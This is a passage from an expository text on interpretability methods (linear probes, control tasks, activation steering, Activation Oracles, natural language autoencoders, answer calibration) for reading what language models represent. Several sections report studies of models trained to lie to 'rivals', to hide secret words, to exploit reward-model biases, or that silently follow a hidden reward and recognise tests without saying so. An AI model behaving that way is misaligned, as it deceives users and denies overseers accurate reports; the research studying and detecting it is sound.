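Neuroscientists often reason similarly about brain scans. They treat the ability to decode information from neural activity as strong evidence that the activity represents it, an inference that Ritchie and his co-authors call the "decoder's dictum". In their reconstruction of the argument, if the brain uses a code, some part of the brain must be able to read it. A neuron plausibly reads other neurons by adding up their weighted signals, as a linear classifier does, so information that a linear classifier can read is in a format the brain could use. The argument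 fits language models rather well, because the attention and feedforward parts of each layer also begin by taking weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream.

Ritchie and colleagues nevertheless reject the dictum, because a classifier will use any difference between two patterns, including differences the brain ignores. In one study, classifiers identified visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1, an early visual area, but with only 65% accuracy from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Decoding can also succeed when the brain represents information differently from how the researcher assumes. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded binary representations of numbers from the features of their decimal form.

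*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) raises a similar problem for language models. Other researchers had decoded places, dates, pain and emotions from models' activations. Barenholtz repeated the analyses with static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that often appear near it. Averaging a sentence's word vectors discards word order, but a decoder could still use the averages to tell descriptions of pain from matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88. The language models did better on several of the tests, sometimes by a wide margin, but decoding alone could not show whether the models represented the property or only had richer word associations. Barenholtz did not test the causal evidence, which is more important.

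Philosophers who think representing something takes more than carrying information about it usually add that the system must use the information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets but also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map represents only the streets to someone using it to find their way. In Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour.

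Harding also requires information and use, and adds that the state must be able to misrepresent. This condition helps explain errors such as judging "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, where the model may have represented "waltzes" as a verb. *Representation in large language models* drops the condition. It also objects to Harding's practice of defining representation relative to a single task, because the resulting claims are less general.

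Yetman argues that some language models meet the stricter standard. Othello-GPT, a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, still made legal moves 99.98% of the time after researchers had retrained it without a quarter of the game's possible lines of play. Memorised sequences can't easily explain that. But Yetman does not think behaviour alone proves representation, because a parent who reaches a school by an unfamiliar route may have used a map or just tried every street.

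Requiring a model to use information, and not just carry it, seems right for the question of what the model can report. If carrying information were enough, the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues would imply that every model represents everything in its prompt. Defenders of the informational view could avoid this by counting only what a linear probe can read, but averaged word vectors would then count as representing pain. The stricter standard is hard to apply, though, because a model may hold information that it would use only in some task nobody has tried, much as people remember phone numbers they haven't dialled for years. So a researcher who calls information "unused" has shown only that the model did not use it in the tasks tested.

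## Reading internal states from outside, and the controls this needs

Working out what a linear probe has measured takes much longer than the minutes it can take to fit one, because a high score can come from a quirk of the prompts or from the probe's ability to memorise.

### Building a linear probe

The first step is to choose a property and write prompts in which it varies independently of similar properties. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows what happens when the properties vary together. Each prompt gave a model the value of an access flag, 0 or 1, and then a user who claimed to be an ally or a rival asked for it. Training rewarded true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. Afterward, Gemma-2-9B gave every rival in the test the wrong value.

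| User | Flag | Answer the game rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

For allies, the flag and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials might be learning either of them. When Jayabahu tested such a probe on rival trials at the last layer, its AUC for the flag was 0.006, which means it ranked the trials almost perfectly in reverse. A second probe, trained on allies and rivals together, scored 1.000 on the same activations. Anyone who took the first probe for a truth probe could have wrongly concluded that the model had erased the truth.

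The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the two properties. It may also have read a leftover copy of the prompt, which stated the flag, but the truth could still be decoded. An AUC far below 0.5 is a good sign of this kind of mistake, because a probe with no information would score about 0.5.

The second step is to label the examples. This is easy when the researcher builds the answer into the prompt, and harder when the label describes what the model did. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve a mathematics problem, and it had an AUC of 0.81. But the label "wrong" covered both attempts that one step had ruined and attempts that could still be rescued. The researchers told these apart by restarting the model up to 16 times from points along each attempt. The probe put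 the chance of a correct answer at 50% or more in 81% of the ruined attempts and 47% of the rescuable ones. The AUC did not show this because most attempts were correct.

A probe's results can also depend on the layer and token position it reads from. In several versions of Jayabahu's experiment, the ally-only probe read the flag perfectly on rival trials in earlier layers and gave reversed readings only in later ones. Trying every layer and reporting the best also inflates the score, since some layer will do well by luck. Subhnil and colleagues avoided this by choosing their layers using only the right-or-wrong labels, before they looked at the kinds of failure.

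Fitting the probe is the easy part. Logistic regression turns an activation *h* into the probability that an example is positive:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h is the weighted sum of the activation's entries, and b is a constant. Training looks for the weights and constant that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The sum measures how much the true labels surprise the probe, and the last term penalises large weights. The penalty matters because a linear probe with more weights than examples can usually fit any labels at all, even random ones. Jayabahu's ally-only probe had 3,584 weights and about 350 examples, so a perfect score on its own training data would have meant nothing.

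A subtler problem is that fitting a new probe for each condition can make differences between probes look like changes in the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the instructions and trained a new ally-only probe on each. Their scores on rival trials ranged from 0.080, which looks like a reversed representation of the truth, to 1.000. A single probe, trained on one reference prompt and reused unchanged, scored at least 0.875 on every variant. It scored 0.986 on the variant where the new probe scored 0.080, so much of the apparent change was in the probes.

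The last step is to test the probe on kinds of item that were not in its training data. A random split can put near-copies of an item in both the training and test sets, so Subhnil and colleagues kept all the attempts at one problem in the same set. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained more than a thousand small neural networks as probes on tasks such as naming a country's capital, then tested them on words that were not in the training data. Of the 591 probes that ranked the right answer in their top ten for at least 95% of the training items, 426 did so for fewer than 10% of the new ones.

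A probe that passes all these tests may still add little to what we could learn without it. Subhnil and colleagues' probe scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a classifier that read only the text of the attempt, and this gain was smaller than the 0.05 they had required in advance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) points out that a probe can also outperform the model's answers without outperforming its logits.

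### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's score is memorisation. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they made up a second task with the same 45 tags, in which every word in the vocabulary got a random tag and kept it wherever it appeared. For a short sentence, the two tasks might look like this:

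| | the | dog | saw | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real task | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | noun |
| Control task | adverb | verb | noun | adverb | preposition |

ELMo can't have learned that "the" is an adverb, because the researchers invented it. A probe can succeed on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Its selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

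selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task. But the large network does nearly as well on the nonsense task, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real one is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may arise because words are easier to recognise there.

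Nadaf's experiment would have produced six false findings without a shuffled-label control. One task was to name an object's usual colour. On all six models, the probes had the right colour among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time. But there were only about eight colours, and probes trained on shuffled labels did as well or better.

A good control accounts for anything else that could raise a probe's score, which need not be word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning would restore the right answer when transplanted. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by distinguishing early activations from late ones. The researchers therefore made control probes by shuffling the labels only among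 activations from the same position. The real probes still outscored the controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC on one model and 0.26 on the other.

Pimentel and colleagues object to selectivity because they think control tasks like Hewitt and Liang's are too unlike language to serve as a yardstick. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on the control task, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure directly penalises a probe's complexity, and researchers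 don't have to search for the right network size.

A control task detects a probe that memorises, but not one that has learned the wrong property. Jayabahu's probe with the score of 0.080 got every held-out ally trial right, so it had found a real pattern, but not the one its name suggested. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

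### Removing and swapping a direction

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is decodable. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher can edit the activation along the direction of the probe's weights and let the remaining layers run. Let *u* be that direction, scaled to length 1. The activation's component along it is u·h, and there are two common edits:

remove: h′ = h − (u·h)u

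swap: h′ = h + (c − u·h)u

In the second, c is the component's typical value for examples of the opposite kind. For example, if a toy activation is h = (5, 0) and the direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), the component of h along u is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Removing it gives (3.2, −2.4), whose component along u is zero. If examples of the opposite kind typically have a component of −3, the swap gives (1.4, −4.8).

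The obvious control is to make the same edit along a random direction. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) used this control on a recurrent model that solves Sudoku, mazes and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Linear probes could decode many facts about the puzzles from the model's activations. But removing the probes' directions either had little effect on performance or reduced it about as much as removing random directions.

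Despite this result, the model may still have used the facts. A probe finds a direction that separates the examples well, but the model may use a different one for the same facts. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) also cites doubts about whether interventions are effective, faithful and selective. An edit may leave some of the information behind. It may also change other properties or produce an activation that never occurs in normal use, and performance then drops because the edit has broken something.

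Swapping one internal value for another gives better evidence than removing it. Damage to the model can explain new mistakes, but it can't easily explain why the model starts giving the specific answer that would be right if the swapped-in value were true.

### When steering works and decoding fails

Nadaf expected to find information that a decoder could read but that did not influence the output. The results mostly showed the opposite.

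The experiment used function vectors. To make one, Nadaf averaged the last-token activations from 15 prompts that contained worked examples of a task, then subtracted the average from 15 prompts without examples. Adding the vector to the activation on a prompt without examples can make the model do the task. The main decoder was the logit lens, which multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if it came from the last layer.

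Of the 72 cases (twelve tasks in each of six models), there were three where the lens could read the answer but steering failed, and ten where steering worked but the lens could not find the answer at any layer. For example, the function vector for capitals made the base version of Llama-3.1-8B give the right capital 88% of the time, while the lens ranked it among the top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time. Nadaf then tried neural-network probes on those ten cases. The probes recovered the answer in five, and every decoder failed in the other five. In one of the recovered cases, naming a word's first letter, the probe scored 91%, compared with 35% for its control and 8% for the lens.

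Those five cases are weaker evidence than they look. Three come from the colour task, where a probe could hardly beat its control. The neural-network probes also read activations from runs without steering, in which the answer may not have been present. When Nadaf applied the lens to steered activations from one Mistral model, the right colour was in the lens's top ten 92% of the time, up from 1%, so that answer was readable. The lens still found almost nothing in the Llama and Gemma models. The scoring was also more lenient for steering, where an answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, while the decoders had to produce the right token immediately.

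Nadaf argues that the vectors carry instructions, such as "find the capital", and that later layers work out the answer. This fits the finding that vectors that steered correctly more than 90% of the time looked like gibberish through the lens. If so, the decoders failed because they were used to look for the answer when the activation held the instruction. Someone checking a model for hidden influences could miss them in the same way.

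### Patchscopes and Activation Oracles

A probe can only find what a researcher thought to train it for. Some newer methods instead use a language model as the decoder, which describes an activation in words.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes Patchscopes, one of the first such methods. The researcher takes an activation from one run of a model, inserts it into a second run with a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and lets the model continue. If both runs use the same model, no training is necessary.

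Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes on questions such as which currency a country uses, where the original text names the country. It averaged 38% with Llama-3.1-8B, even though a correct answer counted if it appeared after insertion at any layer. A successor that trains the decoder got 64%, but so did the same Llama model when given only the original text and the question, without activations. The researchers could also train a model to reconstruct the text from the activations well enough to answer many of the questions. A decoder may therefore recover the prompt's content and answer from its own general knowledge, and tests like these can't detect when this happens.

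Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to get around this by testing for information that was not in the text. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model with extra training on about a million examples. Some examples ask about the instructions behind a conversation, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest ask for the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. The researchers insert an activation *v* by adding it to the oracle's own activation *h* at a placeholder token:

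h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the inserted activation the same length as the one already there, so the oracle can take activations from different layers.

The hardest test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that earlier researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On models that followed hidden instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. Oracles also had to identify the tastes of invented people when the prompt contained only a name. Those for the open models got about 14% right, up from 5% without training, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%.

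These scores are low, but they are good evidence that the information came from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on the original model and then used it on a version that had learned the secret word later, so the oracle's own weights had never contained the word.

Oracles invent things more often on some questions than on others, and there is no general figure. The oracle missed the secret word about four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues warn that nobody trained it to express uncertainty, so it often answers with little evidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that oracles remain hard to evaluate, because they can still answer many questions by reconstructing the surrounding text. As partial remedies, it proposes better training conversations and using activations from several layers at once.

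### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers, which limits what researchers can teach them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the questions. Their method, developed at Anthropic, trains two copies of the model together. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to produce the original activation. The verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes. The score is

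fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

so 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect.

This reward does not require the description to be true, or even to be in English. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a model reading the text must be "thinking about". They also penalised drift from that starting point. Joint training raised the score from 0.3–0.4 after the first stage to 0.6–0.8.

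The two copies could in principle have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information the reconstructor uses is in the plain meaning of the descriptions.

They also tested whether the model uses what the descriptions pick out. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation outright had no effect.

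In another test, the system prompt revealed a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common. This is better evidence than the rabbit example because the edit contained no number for the model to copy. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

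In the most convincing case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without saying so. They read descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. This flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, which roughly indicates the false-alarm rate. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its output. The measure also misses cases. In one scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, it detected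 less awareness than the model expressed in writing, and even the descriptions right beside the written remark didn't mention a test.

Natural language autoencoders invent details at a rate the researchers call substantial, and the rate did not fall with training. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Broad themes were right more often than specifics, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. But the researchers could only check claims about the text. The method is interesting because it also makes claims about what the model is thinking, and nobody knows how often the verbalizer invents those.

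### Whose report is it?

A description of an activation is the decoder's report about the model, not a self-report by the model. Li and colleagues found that when a decoder had learned facts that the target model hadn't, its descriptions often included those facts.

The same doubt applies to one of the best results for natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Its training data included a fake Oxford study of those biases. Agents with an autoencoder could work out the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing that data, and the autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the study.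 Karvonen and colleagues' test is cleaner because their decoder was copied from the model before it learned the secret.

Models seem to be better at decoding their own activations than other models are. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a trained Llama decoder answered 61% of questions from Llama's activations, while a decoder built from another company's model, Ministral, answered about 8%. This looks like privileged access, so one might argue that a copy of the model is close enough to the model itself.

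A model's advantage in decoding its own activations has a simpler explanation in its architecture. Training shapes a model's later layers to work with the activations its earlier layers produce, and a copy inherits this fit. Another model arranges its information differently and has to learn an unfamiliar format. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that everything a language model does is a computation on its hidden states. A model that classifies the sentiment of a review reads its own activations to do so, but we don't call that introspection. We should therefore expect any such model to have an advantage in decoding itself, whether or not it can inspect its own states.

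A verbalizer's report leaves less room for new inferences than the model's own, because the verbalizer sees only a single activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered asking Opus 4.6 afterwards whether it had been in a test. They point out that the question lets the model reread the whole conversation and notice clues it had missed, and that the answer is useful only if it is honest. A verbalizer can still make some inferences of its own, so a vivid description may contain a conclusion that the model never reached.

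## Getting the fullest report from the model

A gap between a model's activations and its answers is weak evidence about what the model can report unless it had a fair chance to answer. Qwen3-0.6B called all 1,200 conclusions valid, but most of the information it had computed about them was still in its logits, the scores that determine its answer. Villuri and colleagues recovered much of that information by changing a single number.

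### Where the verdict went missing

A language model had made each of the 600 false conclusions by making one small edit to a valid one, usually reversing a claim. Those edits might have had a recognizable style, so the researchers generated 503 more false conclusions with fixed rules. Qwen3-0.6B output YES for all of those too. It also output YES every time the researchers listed the two options in the other order.

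The probe's score of 0.96 also needed checking, because a false sentence may just sound less plausible than a true one. Without the premises in the prompt, a probe still scored 0.82, so a good part of the signal did not come from deduction. But some false versions used the same words as the true conclusion and only swapped the roles. On those, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them, so the model had done at least some of the logic.

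To see how far the verdict got, Villuri and colleagues measured the margin between the two possible answers:

margin = logit of YES − logit of NO

When forced to choose between the two words, the model picks YES if the margin is above zero. The researchers scored the margin as if it were a probe, without training anything.

| What the tester reads | AUC |
|---|---|
| The answer | 0.500 |
| The margin | 0.887 |
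| The activations, through a probe | 0.964 |

The margin was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it was above zero for every conclusion, so the answer was always YES. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

The ten invented margins below have roughly the same average, spread and ranking as the real ones. V marks a valid conclusion and x an invalid one.

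```
                   x  x  x Vx Vx  V  V  V
|---------|---------|---------|---------|
0         1         2         3         4
^                            ^
old threshold                new threshold
```

With the threshold at 0, the model answers YES ten times and is right five times. Raising the threshold to 2.9 changes the five answers with the lowest margins to NO. Four of those five conclusions are invalid, and four of the five above the threshold are valid, so accuracy rises from 50% to 80% while the AUC stays at 0.88.

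The researchers fitted the real threshold with one logical structure left out at a time, as they had for the probe. It was about 2.93 each time and raised the answers' accuracy from 50% to 81%. The median margin worked equally well as a threshold, but using it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. The probe got 90% right, so a fair threshold reduces its lead over the answers from 40 percentage points to 9.

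The four worked examples also raised accuracy to about 81%, in much the same way. They lowered the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. The conclusions mostly kept their order (the rank correlation was 0.79), and the AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples don't seem to have taught the model much logic.

The threshold also explains most of the model's sensitivity to wording. The researchers tried 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order across five models. Accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, and beyond about two standard deviations it was no better than chance. The ranking changed far less than accuracy did. The problem can't originate in the final stage of training, which rewards answers that people like, because Qwen3-0.6B already leaned heavily towards YES before that stage.

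### Three diagnoses

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might carry no information. Each has its own pattern of AUC scores.

| Diagnosis | Answer | Margin | Probe | Remedy they predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | about 0.5 | high | high | A new threshold or a better prompt |
| Concealed | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | high | Only access to the activations |
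| Absent | about 0.5 | low | about as low | None |

Qwen3-0.6B's trouble with logic was mostly miscalibration. A little was concealment, since the probe outperformed the margin by 0.076, compared with 0.010 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.008 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

The prediction for concealed information is probably too strong, because the margin is measured with one particular prompt, and another prompt can change how the final activation lines up with the answer tokens. When Qwen3-4B was asked to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the margin's AUC fell to 0.03 with one ordering of the options, which means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed. Changing the threshold can't correct a reversed ranking. The same model did very well when it could answer YES or NO. This pattern doesn't fit any row of the table.

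The maze task, in which the model judges where a series of moves ends, tests whether the method finds a gap on every task. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to every question. On the longer lists of moves, where the probe had found little, the margin scored only 0.54, so the diagnosis was that the model lacked the information. On the shorter lists, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70, which suggests that the model had computed part of the answer.

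Even with a good threshold, a model may not give a usable answer. When the models wrote their answers freely, Qwen3-4B got 93% of the logic items right and Qwen3-8B only 85%. Qwen3-8B wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies, and the researchers scored those as wrong. When they restricted it to those two words, it got 94% right.

The researchers adopted this design after finding problems with a more common one, in which a model writes a conclusion and a probe predicts whether it is correct. A classifier that used ten visible features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness as well as the probes did, or better. For Qwen3-4B under strict grading, the classifier scored 0.947 on new material, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-conclusions, which any reader could spot. The activations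 may have held information that the written answers did not, but this design could not show it.

These results cover models of up to 8 billion parameters and synthetic problems in English. The researchers did not change activations to test whether the model used the verdict, and the tasks gave models no reason to hide what they had worked out. The small remaining gap may not carry over to factual recall, where an earlier study the researchers cite measured a 40% gap between internal scores and output probabilities.

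### Answer bias and how to correct it

Long before this study, *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that models given a few examples favour answers that are frequent in the prompt, answers near its end, and common tokens. The usual correction, called calibration, estimates this bias from an input with no content, such as "N/A", and removes it from the real predictions. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaced "N/A" with random words from the test material, and *Beyond Performance* (2024) used the examples already in the prompt. Four examples were often enough to match the next best method, though considerable bias remained.

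Calibrating on empty inputs raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy only to 56%. The model's estimated lean toward one answer changed by two standard deviations depending on which placeholder replaced the input, so a tester should estimate it from real items.

Answer bias is common in other models too. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on questions such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. They scored each model by the lower of two accuracies, one for items where the right answer was yes and one for items where it was no, so a model that always answers yes scores 0. Only nine of the 29 beat chance. Rewriting a negated question without changing its meaning could shift accuracy by up to 64 percentage points.

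Frontier models have these biases too. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave ten of them moral dilemmas, sometimes asking whether they approved of an action and sometimes whether they opposed it. A model with a settled view should say yes to one question and no to the other. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.91 towards "no". Swapping the order of the answers showed that 0.70 came from the word itself and 0.21 from its position as the last option.

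With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no bias on that test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model leaned by 0.42 towards the label that affirmed what the question proposed. Reasoning reduced some of these biases but not others.

Huang's best remedy was to drop the answer codes and let the models state their decisions in their own words. A second model then recorded which option each had chosen. Judges from two different model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies. The decisions also correlated well with the same models' earlier ratings on numerical scales (typically 0.87). Because moral dilemmas have no answer key, these results show consistency rather than accuracy, but the same procedure would work for factual questions.

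### Reading probabilities or asking for a judgement

Linguists had already argued over whether to test a model's knowledge by asking it questions. To find out whether a model has learned grammar, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is", or ask it which word is more likely to come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two approaches on six models, the largest from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. Reading the probabilities nearly always worked better. They concluded that a model's failure on a prompt can't establish that it lacks the linguistic knowledge being tested.

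Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed an explanation from developmental psychology. Infants look towards a named object months before they can say its name. Similarly, a model can have the grammar needed to judge a sentence but fail a question about it, because it must also interpret the question. In 13 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, asking questions generally lowered performance more in the smaller models than in the larger ones.

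Later work reversed the result for large models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 models. Asking a model did better than reading its probabilities at 70 billion parameters and above, but worse below that. A model's probabilities are therefore not an upper limit on what it can report. The two methods agreed only weakly on individual items, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

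*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) offers a reason why asking a model to choose between two sentences, known as forced choice, can reveal more than comparing their probabilities. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Models rarely write emphatic capitals unprompted, so both answers are improbable, and comparing their probabilities is a poor way to tell which is better. Forced choice avoids this problem. The largest Gemma 4 model chose correctly up to 95.3% of the time, far more often than it gave the right sentence the higher probability. Asking for a yes-or-no judgement on one sentence at a time was generally the weakest method. When Pasternak replaced the capitals with random symbols, which models are even less likely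 to write, accuracy fell more for probabilities than for forced choice.

A forced choice needs a correction for order, because models may favour the first option or the letter A. Pasternak ran each pair both ways round and counted it as correct if

log P(A | good sentence is A) + log P(B | good sentence is B) > log P(B | good sentence is A) + log P(A | good sentence is B)

A constant preference for the letter A adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out.

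All of these probability methods treat the model's first token as its answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that this token often differs from the answer a chat model goes on to write, especially when the model may refuse. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers generally scored higher than first-token answers on a broad multiple-choice exam. Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern on the logic items, so both kinds of answer are worth collecting.

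### Many samples, and time to think

If a company doesn't provide logits, a tester can ask the same question repeatedly instead. Suppose a model picks between YES and NO at random in proportion to their probabilities. On the number line above, the conclusion with a margin of 1.9 would get a NO about 13% of the time, and the one at 4.0 about 2%. A tester who asked each question several hundred times could rank the conclusions fairly well from the text alone.

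For questions with many possible answers, researchers often count a success if any of several samples is correct. This is useless for yes-or-no questions, where two random guesses include the right answer 75% of the time. It works better for obscure facts, which a model is unlikely to guess. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, took up to 100 samples per question from three models, with reasoning switched on or off. Reasoning raised the success rate in every case and sometimes nearly doubled it, even though most of the questions needed no intermediate steps. So a model can miss a fact in all 100 samples without reasoning, yet be able to state it with reasoning on.

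*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) estimated how common this is. It counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. By this measure, frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, but they couldn't directly recall 26% to 34%. With reasoning, the failures dropped to 11% or 12%. The definitions exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a model had to pass only one of two storage tests but had to answer all four recall questions correctly.

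When answering open questions, models found it harder to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club than to name the club where Oasis first played. When they could choose from options that included the right answer, reversed questions like the first were no harder. Because the options give the model part of the answer, the wrong ones have to be as plausible as the right one. Calderon and colleagues matched theirs by type and theme.

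Reasoning makes a model's report fuller but harder to interpret. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, up from 20.6% without reasoning, because the extra tokens gave the model more computation even though they were meaningless. Real reasoning helped more, largely because the model recalled related facts while reasoning. A correct answer after reasoning therefore shows that the model can report the fact, but the model may have found or worked out the answer only while writing. Qwen3-0.6B got 90% of the logic items right after up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, about as many as the probe got right without any reasoning.

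Some gaps persist when researchers ask for a confidence score. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested models on arithmetic problems with a wrong result planted in an early step. In all five model set-ups, a probe detected the planted error with an AUC above 0.98. The models' stated confidence took only two values, and high-confidence answers were wrong as often as low-confidence ones.

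But the probe and the confidence question measured different things. The probe detected a bad earlier step and was itself near chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. Asking the model whether an earlier step contains an error would be a fairer comparison. The planted numbers also differed from the right ones in digits, units or size, so surface cues may explain part of the probe's success.

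### A checklist before calling anything unreportable

1. Ask the model for exactly what the probe decodes, in a prompt that contains everything the answer requires.
2. Test how well a classifier does from the visible text alone, and from parts of the prompt that shouldn't be enough by themselves.
3. Score the items where the right answer is yes separately from those where it is no. A model that gives one answer to everything may only have a badly placed threshold.
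4. Measure the margin between the possible answers, or estimate it from repeated samples. An AUC far below 0.5 means that the information is there but the labels are reversed.
5. Fit a new threshold for each prompt on a separate set of items, then compare the model's accuracy with the probe's on the same test items.
6. Reword the question, negate it, reverse the option order and change the answer labels.
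7. Offer the right answer beside an equally plausible wrong one, in both orders.
8. Let the model answer in its own words and have a second model record the answer. Count replies without an answer separately from wrong ones.
9. Add worked examples from other problems, so that they don't give away the answer.
10. Let the model reason first, and repeat the test with meaningless filler of the same length.
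11. Choose the best of these methods on one set of items and compare it with the probe on another. Publish the remaining gap with its margin of error and a list of every method tried.

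## Measured gaps between internal states and answers

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful measurement of a gap between a model's internal states and its answers. It tested whether three open models hold more simple facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a bus, than they express.

### A definition of hidden knowledge

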